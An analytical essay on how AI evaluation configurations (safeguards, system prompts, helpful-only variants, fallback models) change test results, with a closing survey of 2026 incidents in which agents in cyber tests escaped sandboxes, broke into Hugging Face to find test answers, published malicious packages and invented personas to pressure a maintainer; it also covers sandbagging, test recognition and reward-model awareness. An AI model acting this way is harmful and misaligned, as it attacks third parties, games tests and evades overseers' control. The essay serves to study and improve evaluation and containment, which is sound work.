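The setup error is the condition people are most likely to leave out when they repeat the result, because nobody planned it and it doesn't fit in a headline. Its effect is also the hardest to judge. If GPT‑5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the extra access wasn't enough on its own. Running the test again without the error would show how much it mattered, and the AI Security Institute could easily afford to do so. The quickest run cost an estimated $50, and the institute puts GPT‑6.2 Astra's median cost at $168.

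Press coverage reported only some of these conditions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) used the time from the fastest run in the headline but included "with safeguards off" in the summary. The summary also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to reassess their resilience now. That advice seems reasonable despite the caveats, because an attacker who obtained an unprotected model would face no classifiers either.

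The AI Security Institute has also had to disclose, in its *Incident Report*, a test run with safeguards off in which agents acted against real people and organizations. Recording network access is therefore useful for safety as well as for interpreting scores.

### Whether outsiders can check a result

Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the research institute Simula, compared the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their main complaint, summarized in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's own test software or very large computing budgets, and others on configurations that the public API doesn't offer.

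The last of these is partly unavoidable, since some of those configurations are too risky to offer publicly. But a developer can let a few trusted outsiders repeat the test and describe the configuration in enough detail that they know what they are repeating. Keeping test software private is harder to justify, at least for tests that wouldn't help attackers. CAISS found similar practices across the industry, and it credits Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models compare with competitors'.

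CAISS also objected to a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This was apparently the original form of Anthropic's safeguard on frontier model development. Hidden safeguards are especially bad for testing because testers can't record a safeguard they don't know about. Someone who measured Fable 5's research skills in its first days could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a limit of the model.

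A third criticism, from Simula, was that the June card reported declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. One was the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning to work against attempts to test it. The summary has to give bad results as much prominence as good ones, because a fuller record of the configuration wouldn't correct the emphasis.

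#### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to report to the EU's AI Office which versions of a model they offer or use and how the safeguards and risks differ between them. They also agree to give independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. There is an exception for models that are no riskier than ones already shown to be safe.

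Asking for both versions is a good rule, because capability tests need one and safeguard tests need the other. But the code doesn't give each configuration a standard name, so a developer could probably follow it and still publish a card as confusing as the one for 5.1.

Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers, and says outside evaluators may test a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. But in the section on prompt injection, it writes that "External evaluations must now be run with our blocking classifiers enabled." If that rule applied to every outside test, no outsider could check Mythos 5.1's cyber scores. The rule may apply only to tests of Fable's robustness, where leaving the classifiers on makes sense.

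METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had API access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. METR didn't specify in its published statement whether any classifiers were on, though one more sentence would have been enough to do so. Any classifiers probably made little difference, since METR was testing AI research skills and not hacking.

### A record form

The form below covers one real test from the 5.1 card, in which Anthropic measured how the model handles malicious requests when it works as a coding agent. I chose this test because it's hard to tell what was running from the name in the card, Mythos 5.1.

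| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Does the model's training lead it to refuse malicious coding requests, and still help with legitimate ones? |
| Name in the report | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Weights | Final snapshot, identical to Fable 5.1 |
| System prompt | Claude Code's default; version not stated |
| Classifiers and fallback | None of the additional safeguards used in deployment |
| Model that answered | Mythos 5.1 throughout, since nothing could trigger a fallback |
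| Tools and network | Standard Claude Code tools; network access and approval settings not stated |
| Thinking and effort | Thinking presumably on, since the API doesn't allow turning it off; effort not stated |
| Account and access route | Not stated |
| Test set and runs | 61 malicious requests and 61 dual-use or benign ones, 10 runs each |
| Grader | Not stated |
| Tester and date | Anthropic, before September 1, 2026 |
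| Faults and changes | Evaluation updated since earlier cards, so older scores differ slightly |
| Result | Refused 90.3% of malicious requests; helped with 98.4% of the others |
| Doesn't show | How many of the malicious requests Fable 5.1's classifiers would have blocked |

The entry for thinking and effort is the most worrying gap, because Gray Swan's labels were wrong for this kind of setting. The missing grader matters too, because somebody had to decide whether a partial answer counted as a refusal. Anthropic surely has this information, and publishing it would help attackers very little.

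A company testing a rented model would need two more fields, one for the cloud platform and one for the version of its own guardrail. The bank's testers would also need a separate form for each of their two red-team setups, one with the chat guardrail and one without. Most entries would be the same on both forms. Filling in the form before the test starts would help a tester notice that they were about to run the wrong setup.

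## Whether behavior in one configuration predicts behavior in another

A test record describes one configuration, and developers offer more configurations than they can test thoroughly. Anthropic's cyber program alone has twelve combinations of model and tier. For most of them, someone has to guess how the model will behave from results on a similar combination. These guesses are fairly safe about what a model knows but much riskier about what it will refuse, because refusals depend on every layer around the model as well as on its training.

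### The same model with and without a system prompt

In Anthropic's test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% on the API without a system prompt, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. On claude.ai, with the site's system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5, at 99.53% compared with 98.54%.

The change is easier to see in the failures, which are whatever remains up to 100%.

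| Model | Failures on the API | Failures on claude.ai | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 11-fold |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 6.7-fold |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 4.2-fold |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 2.5-fold |

There is no fixed conversion between a model's API score and its claude.ai score. Suppose a company knew both of Opus 5's scores but only the API score for Fable 5.1. If it assumed that the claude.ai prompt helps both models equally, it would expect Fable 5.1 to fail 2.1% of the time on claude.ai, more than four times the actual rate.

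The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The two models are 1.67 points apart on the API and 0.99 points apart on claude.ai, and both gaps are larger than the combined error margins. Even at the extremes of those margins, Fable 5.1's reduction is at least 8-fold and Opus 5's is under 3-fold.

The three older models are in the same order in both columns, with Fable 5 best and Opus 5 worst. A company using API scores to predict the order on claude.ai would have been right about those three but wrong about the newest model, which is usually the one it wants a prediction for.

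This is probably because a system prompt fixes only the failures its instructions address. The claude.ai prompt substantially reduces how often Fable 5.1 gives related details after refusing a drug request, whereas Opus 5 presumably failed more often in ways the prompt doesn't cover. The setups may also differ, since each model can have its own version of the claude.ai prompt, and Opus 5's average can include answers it gave without thinking.

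The prompt also makes the models refuse more harmless requests. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests on the API and 0.34% (± 0.06) on claude.ai. Opus 5's rate rose from 0.09% (± 0.02) to 0.47% (± 0.08), and Sonnet 5's from 0.59% (± 0.05) to 1.54% (± 0.10). For every 10,000 requests of each kind, the prompt prevents about 486 harmful answers from Fable 5.1 and adds 34 unnecessary refusals. Real users send far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so the ratio would be less favorable on a live site, though the prompt still seems worthwhile for a consumer product. These tests ran without the production classifiers, so a security engineer using Fable 5.1 would have far more than 0.34% of requests blocked.

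#### Longer conversations

In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, a simulated user tries to steer the model toward harm over a conversation, and the model has to respond appropriately throughout. The child-safety results show the same jump between setups, with much wider margins.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
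| Sonnet 5 | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |
| Fable 5 | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) |
| Mythos 5 | 89% (± 5) | Not available |

Fable 5.1 again moves from last place on the API to first on claude.ai. Its last place could be chance here, because the API margins of error overlap, but its 16-point improvement on claude.ai is too large to be chance.

The last two rows happen to provide a check on the noise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and without a system prompt or production safeguards they are the same configuration under two names, so any difference between them should come from run-to-run variation. They differ by one point on child safety and by four points (58% and 54%) in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the margins are ± 14. A four-point gap between two models on the suicide and self-harm test therefore means very little. The claude.ai prompt raised Fable 5.1 from 60%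 to 94% on the same test, which is clearly more than noise.

Even within a single configuration, scores on short conversations don't predict scores on long ones well. On the API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety, but to only 84% of the longer conversations. The two tests use different grading rules, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a company that tests its chatbot only with single questions could easily miss a weakness that appears after several turns.

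#### Prompts that make behavior worse

The direction of the effect has been more consistent than its size. Anthropic also found that the claude.ai prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both short and long conversations. But that prompt contains safety instructions, and a customer's prompt may ask for something quite different.

The MASK test measures whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure from a user or a system prompt. On its 904 public prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, the model recognized the claim as false and judged it low-harm, and it then complied.

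The invented bank writes its own prompt for its customer chat, so neither the API score nor the claude.ai score describes how that chat behaves. The prompt probably covers account questions in detail and barely mentions self-harm, and a distressed customer might therefore get responses closer to the API behavior. Anthropic encourages companies on the API to add safeguards like those in its own prompt, but the bank would have to run the conversations again to find out how much they help.

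### When another model takes over

Developers also infer in the other direction, from the permissive configuration to the public one. In June 2026, Anthropic measured Mythos 5's alignment, meaning how far it avoids behavior such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. It wrote that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. It also applied Mythos 5's results on resisting attacks to Fable 5 "by extension".

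This reasoning applies to the answers that Fable itself writes, but not to the flagged requests that an Opus model answers. Those requests can make up most of the traffic on coding agents. In Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1 on such agents, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests.

In September, Anthropic tested the full system with its automated behavioral audit, in which one model acts out a scenario from a largely handwritten list, another responds, and a third judges the transcript on several dozen measures. The main audit ran about 4,100 investigations per model, some with real tools on isolated computers. The fallback test ran about 720 per model and simulated every tool result.

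Fable 5.1 ran with all its classifiers. Flagged cyber requests went to Opus 4.8, and flagged requests about biology or AI research went to Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 ran with every classifier except the cyber ones, and a flagged conversation stopped instead of passing to another model.

Anthropic found minor regressions on several measures when fallback was on, which it attributes to less aligned models taking over. Opus 4.8 is the more likely cause, because Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 on overall misaligned behavior in the main audit. Mythos 5.1 also helped slightly more with prohibited cyberattacks, because nothing was screening for them.

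The June inference was therefore roughly right, but it was still worth testing. The test could not separate the effect of the cyber classifiers from the effect of what happened after a block, because the two configurations differed in both. A third run, with all the classifiers on and no fallback, would separate them.

An average can also hide a large change in a few conversations. If fallback happened in 5% of conversations and the fallback model scored a full point worse on the ten-point scale, the overall average would move by only 0.05 points. A separate score for the conversations in which fallback occurred would show the change. A worse score there wouldn't necessarily mean more danger, since the fallback model is older and less able to help an attacker. Anthropic notes that at scores this low, the misuse measures mostly reflect willingness to give slight help.

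#### Cyber ability by inference

Anthropic inferred Fable 5.1's cyber ability solely from Opus 4.8's results. This inference is convincing for writing exploits, which all four published evaluations require. It is less convincing for finding flaws in source code, because Anthropic deliberately lets Fable 5.1 do that for everyone. When the classifiers allow such a request, Fable 5.1 answers it, so Mythos 5.1's results are probably a better guide than Opus 4.8's. Testing flaw-finding alone, with Fable 5.1's classifiers on, would show how much of Mythos 5.1's ability the public gets.

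Outside evaluators had a similar problem with Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes their choice between a "pure" score, which tries to exclude Opus 4.8's answers, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. It also reports that evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered, because Claude Code recorded the switch between models as a separate event. They couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly.

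Both scores are legitimate. A practical score predicts how the product will perform for a customer, while a pure score is closer to the model's own ability, unless the evaluator drops the flagged tasks and scores only those that looked harmless. If a benchmark triggers no classifiers, which an evaluator can confirm by counting the flags, Fable and Mythos should score the same apart from noise.

### Variants trained to refuse less

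Helpful-only models have different weights from the standard models, so a tester can't assume that any behavior carries over. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) examined how much else changes when a developer trains refusals away. They studied five existing models: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two modified versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

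The models had little in common. Jinx, one of the Qwen versions, was often badly misaligned even on ordinary questions and suggested dangerous or criminal actions. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 was occasionally misaligned, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users more. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, so a capability test that relied on it could underestimate the risk.

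Khursheed and colleagues also gave the models a system prompt that told them to refuse harmful requests. Most kept helping, though they could follow other system prompts. A tester therefore can't rely on added instructions to turn a helpful-only model back into something like the released one.

The most important finding for capability tests is about sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one can. The researchers gave each model simple arithmetic, a goal to pursue, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the regular version. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their regular counterparts, or less.

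A helpful-only model that hides its ability would defeat the purpose of testing it. But an ordinary capability test doesn't give the model a goal that conflicts with a good score, and the problem appeared in only one of the five models. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 500 transcripts from helpful-only Mythos 5.1 on biology and chemistry tests, and in 300 from the regular model on cyber tests. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The check was light and relied on reading transcripts, so it would be more likely to catch a model that reasons openly about failing than one that just gives weak answers.

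#### How the developer removes the refusals

To find out where the faults come from, Khursheed and colleagues trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Simple training on compliance with harmful requests reproduced many of the faults. When they used the same amount of harmless data instead, the models kept refusing harmful requests and showed no serious misalignment. Retraining by itself had much less effect, so the compliance training probably caused the faults.

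The researchers then also trained models in a consistent helpful-only character, based on a written description. These models were less misaligned and more willing to follow a system prompt that told them to refuse. But they still tended to validate users' delusions, and the versions that had also learned from synthetic documents about the character sandbagged more than the regular models. Models called "helpful-only" can have different side effects, so a developer that reports a helpful-only score should describe roughly how it made the model.

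*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT‑4o scored 7% on a measure of misalignment before any further training. Further training on some datasets, including harmless human-written data, raised the score to as much as three times that level. A permissive variant may therefore need a full retest after every update, even a small one on harmless material.

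These side effects resemble emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. It is less common than early reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT‑4o but found it in only 2 of 12 open models and called it "far from universal". A cyber variant such as GPT‑5.5‑Cyber may well not have it, but we can't tell from the original model's alignment results.

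#### Knowledge survives the removal of safeguards

A model's knowledge changes far less. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, on open models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They tested each model before and after removing its refusals by retraining it or editing its weights.

The study measured knowledge and compliance separately. It tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions related to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless in themselves. It scored the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal couldn't lower the score. It tested compliance with open-ended dangerous questions written for the study, and another model judged whether each response helped.

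On the biology tests, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. With safeguards removed, they complied with up to 95%. Their knowledge scores barely changed, ranging in both conditions from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied compliance by knowledge to estimate "effective dangerous capability". The "safety gap", the difference in this estimate before and after removal, grew with model size because larger models had more knowledge, and safety training had reduced their compliance without removing that knowledge.

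Testing the released models would have missed almost all of this growth, because the estimate for most of them stayed below 0.05 at every size. A model's strict configuration can therefore look equally safe from one generation to the next while the danger from a stolen or modified copy increases.

Multiple-choice tests measure only part of a model's capability, though. On harmless trivia questions with open answers, the retrained models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, while the models with edited weights did about as well as before. A helpful-only model can therefore match the released model on multiple-choice tests and still give worse answers when it has to write them itself.

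For the largest Llama model, the researchers removed safeguards from a compressed copy that stored its weights at lower precision. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but can slightly change its answers. A fair comparison needs the same compression in the versions with and without safeguards, and a tester should record the compression used for any open model.

#### Caution with tools

Safety training can also have effects that later training doesn't erase. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested open models on 144 simulated tasks that involved using tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but easy to carry out recklessly, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. All 19 models scored poorly on safety at first, including four that their developers had already trained for safety. That earlier training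 apparently did little to make the four models careful agents.

Plaut then trained those four models to act more safely, and afterwards to be more helpful. After the second round, 84% of the safety gain remained, measured against models that had received only the helpfulness training. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's results, because the helpfulness training rewarded completing the tasks and wasn't designed to make the models comply with harmful requests. It suggests that refusals and caution are separate enough that a model could lose one and keep the other. A permissive cyber model might write an exploit on request and still ask before acting on a live system. But the four models Plaut retrained had at most 14 billion parameters, so a tester would have to check a large commercial model directly.

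### Models that recognize a test

To show that a model can do something, a tester only has to see it succeed. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts this with alignment tests, which have to establish whether a model will misbehave. That depends on the circumstances, including whether the model thinks it is being tested.

Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.1 with a tool that turns the model's internal activations into short descriptions in plain English. In one long simulated conversation, the model gave good support to a user who had become very dependent on it. The descriptions included "reward-model scoring example", although nobody had mentioned grading.

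A test can make a model look either better or worse than it is in real use. People usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, but the tool also found cases where it behaved worse. In some transcripts, the model seemed to think that the environment was fake and that the test was about refusing, and it complied anyway. In others, it took an unauthorized action in a setting it seemed to consider fake. These cases came mostly from an early snapshot and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common the behavior is. The tool's descriptions of what the model represents may also be wrong.

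Test configurations often differ from production in ways that could show the model it is being tested, such as a missing system prompt, invented customers or tools that respond too neatly. Anthropic lists flaws in its simulated computers among the blind spots of its audit for this reason. If two configurations contain different clues of this kind, the clues may account for some of the difference between their scores.

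Recognizing the evaluation may also explain part of the sandbagging result. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the regular Opus 4.5 often identified the arithmetic task as an evaluation and rejected the setup, whereas the helpful-only version put its assigned goal first. The regular model might sandbag more in a scenario it didn't recognize as an evaluation. A fair comparison would need a version of the task that both models find believable.

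Behavior can also depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three methods that developers might use to reduce emergent misalignment. The resulting models looked aligned on existing tests but could still misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues. Since configurations usually have different system prompts, a cue could be present in one and absent from another. Khursheed and colleagues searched their character-trained models for such cues and found none that consistently caused misbehavior. This is encouraging, but no search can cover every prompt a customer might write.

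Rare behavior is also hard to predict simply because a test sample may not include it. Even if Mythos 5.1 worked around its safeguards in 0.01% of completions, the upper limit from staff use, a random sample of 4,100 completions would contain such a case less than half the time. Anthropic's audit improves the odds of finding one by using scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior and running many conversations per investigation. But a clean test result in any configuration is still weak evidence that behavior this rare won't occur in millions of real conversations, so monitoring is needed to catch it.

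### Why the layers can't simply be multiplied

A developer that has tested each safeguard separately may be tempted to combine the results by multiplying the failure rates, on the theory that a harmful answer has to get past every layer.

If a hypothetical model complies with 5.33% of harmful prompts, which is Fable 5.1's failure rate on the API, and a classifier misses 1% of the same prompts overall, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 0.05% of the prompts, or about 1 in 1,900, get past both. This estimate is correct only if the classifier is no more likely to miss the prompts the model complies with than any others. If it misses 10% of those prompts, ten times as many get through.

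| Out of 100,000 harmful prompts | Misses are independent | Classifier misses 10% of those the model complies with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model complies | 5,330 | 5,330 |
| Classifier misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both fail | 53 | 533 |
| Harmful answers that get through | 0.05% | 0.53% |

Both columns are consistent with the same two test results. In the worst case, the model would comply with all 1,000 of the prompts the classifier misses, and 1% would get through. The separate results show only that the combined rate is between zero and 1%. The combined rate equals the model's compliance rate multiplied by the classifier's miss rate *on the prompts the model complies with*, and a separate test of the classifier doesn't measure that miss rate.

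The layers are likely to share weaknesses. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate, such as an academic exercise. If the model mistakes a harmful request for coursework, the classifier may well do the same. System prompts and classifiers can also share weaknesses. The prompt on claude.ai removes most of Fable 5.1's failures, and the 0.47% that remain are probably harder than average for a classifier too.

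A classifier with a 1% miss rate on cyberattacks would still miss nearly all of Fable 5.1's harmful answers about drugs, because it was trained to catch only cyberattacks.

Attackers also keep trying prompts until one works and then reuse it, so a jailbreak could work nearly every time even if the combined rate on a fixed test set is 0.05%. The rate is useful for estimating how much casual misuse gets through, but much less useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker.

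FAR.AI's estimate of effective dangerous capability also multiplies two measures, compliance and knowledge, and needs similar care. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proxy, because they measured knowledge with harmless questions. If a model answers dangerous questions less well than harmless ones, the estimate overstates its dangerous capability. Their main finding doesn't depend much on this, because compliance rose sharply while knowledge stayed level.

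### What carries over, and how to check the rest

How far a result carries over depends mainly on whether the two configurations have the same weights and whether the same model answers.

| Property | Same weights, different safeguards | Separately trained variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Carries over | Mostly carries over |
| Skill at a task | Carries over if no safeguard steps in | Often similar, but written answers may get worse |
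| Refusing harmful requests | Doesn't carry over; even the ranking of models can change | Doesn't carry over |
| Over-refusal | Doesn't carry over | Doesn't carry over |
| Honesty and staying within permissions | Roughly carries over while the same model answers and the system prompts are similar | Needs a new test |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Doesn't carry over | Doesn't carry over |

The entry on honesty and permissions has the least support. It rests largely on one audit of about 720 simulated investigations per model, in which the regressions were minor.

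When a result doesn't carry over according to the table, a paired test can usually settle the question. The tester sends the same prompts to both configurations within a short period, and the same grader judges the answers without knowing which configuration produced them. The results should include which model answered and which layer blocked, because a total doesn't show either. Running one of the configurations twice is worth the extra effort, because the difference between the two runs shows how much is noise. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scores showed this by accident.

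The tester should compare the results prompt by prompt as well as in total. Two configurations might each fail on 50 prompts out of 1,000 but share only 10 of those failures. Their scores would be identical, but the result for a particular prompt in one configuration would not reliably predict the result in the other.

A paired test of two layers can be small. In the example above, the tester would send about 1,900 harmful prompts to the model with the classifier off and collect the roughly 100 conversations in which it complied. Running only those conversations through the classifier would show how often it misses cases that the model also failed to refuse. The classifier should miss about 1 of the 100 if the misses are independent, or about 10 if its miss rate on such cases is 10%. Five or more misses would be strong evidence against independence, because that many would occur less than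 1% of the time if the true rate were 1%.

The bank could do this with its own guardrail, since Bedrock lets customers run text through a guardrail without calling a model. It has no way to switch off the developer's classifiers or run them separately, so for those it needs the developer to publish the joint result. A developer that already runs both tests on the same prompts could produce that result with almost no extra work.

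## Containing tests that run with safeguards off

When testers disable a model's classifiers to see how much it can do, the test environment has to protect everyone outside it. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Meta each acknowledged that models had acted against real people or systems during cybersecurity tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AI Security Institute | Meta |
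| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | An unreleased research model, GPT‑5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an unreleased research model, an early Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5, GPT‑5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Safeguards off | Classifiers, production system prompt, automatic review of risky actions | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Developers' cyber classifiers | Not published |
| Intended network access | Software packages only | None | Open internet | Apparently none |
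| Actual network access | Open internet, after models broke through the package server | Open internet, through a setup mistake | Open internet | Open internet, through a setup mistake |
| How it came to light | Alert about related activity | Search of old transcripts | Alert about outgoing data | Not published |
| Time before discovery | 8 days from the first break-in at Hugging Face | About seven months in the longest case | Up to three days | Not published |

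### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on July 21. It had been running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, on GPT‑5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. The models worked in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and could install software only through an internal server that fetched packages from public sources. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

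According to OpenAI's later technical report, staff had seen warning signs for weeks:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through the package server, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
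- On July 5, after the server had crashed, responders found signs that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. By July 8, agents were back on the internet.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, but didn't know which model was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. On July 19, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems led OpenAI to investigate further. On July 20, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realized the agents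 were behind the break-in.

The June 27 response looks like the worst miss, because the responders had correctly identified the source but let it continue. The July 5 response was better but too narrow. It closed the known holes but left agents with access to a complicated shared server that could reach the internet.

After July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut outbound network access and removed the package server from the test environment. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with two independent layers of network control around them. It has also extended its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, to frontier training and testing.

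OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection when it already knew about the incident. An earlier page wouldn't have helped if the person who received it had decided, as in June, to let the run continue. The more useful change may therefore be the August rule, which requires staff to halt a flagged process unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

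### Anthropic's three incidents, then a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, a security-testing contractor. In each, Anthropic asked the model to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden text. It told the model that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

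In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The research model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's system. All three models still had their safety training. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

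Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found that those runs also had internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and at some point found a way onto the internet and broke into a third party's machine.

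Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, covering far more than its cyber tests. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This broader search is much better evidence than the earlier one, though it still relies on a model to recognize misbehavior in transcripts of other models.

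Anthropic has since added live monitors that halt a test or training run if the model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### An open network at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran 122 attempts at simulated company networks with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT‑5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

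Both of GPT‑5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so 1 of its 35 runs had any, compared with 9 of Mythos 5's 43. Mythos 5 looks worse, but the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour of the alert it ended every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic both took longer to discover their incidents, but the institute's alert came from general security monitoring not designed to watch tests. The institute acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a reason for granting that access, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action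 during a run.

### Meta, and another case from OpenAI

Much less is known about Meta's case. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta confirmed that Muse Spark 1.1 could reach the internet because its evaluator had set up the test wrongly, and that the model then took advantage of a security weakness at a company Meta didn't name. The news site The Information reported that the model had also altered that company's internal environment, but Meta hadn't confirmed this. Without a full incident report from Meta, outsiders can't tell which safeguards were off, who discovered the problem or how long that took.

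Irregular ran that environment too. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) added a case from Irregular's tests, separate from the Hugging Face one. Its models had also been told that there was no internet access, and they had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. One contractor's environment had therefore exposed models from three developers to the internet.

### Where Anthropic and Irregular differ

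Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the case in which a fictional company's name matched a real domain. Irregular's engineers had checked that the company didn't exist but missed the little-known domain. The site lacked common protections, so most leading models could have broken into it. Irregular concludes that the incident doesn't show anything particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific model.

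In July, Anthropic largely agreed. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, blamed a misunderstanding with its partner, and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By early September, it had changed its view of the models. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic still treats the open network as the immediate cause, but it also faults how the models reasoned and acted. It now regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

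I find the September view more convincing. Irregular's argument explains why the break-in was easy, but a model can be wrong to attempt even an easy break-in. Irregular itself reports that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to leave the blame on the test environment, but its later account doesn't do that.

The two companies also describe the extent of the problem differently. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents and another challenge in the fourth. Both accounts could be true if the scenarios shared one network fault. But fixing only the matching name would have left the other three incidents possible. Neither company has said publicly who was supposed to check the connection.

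### Four causes

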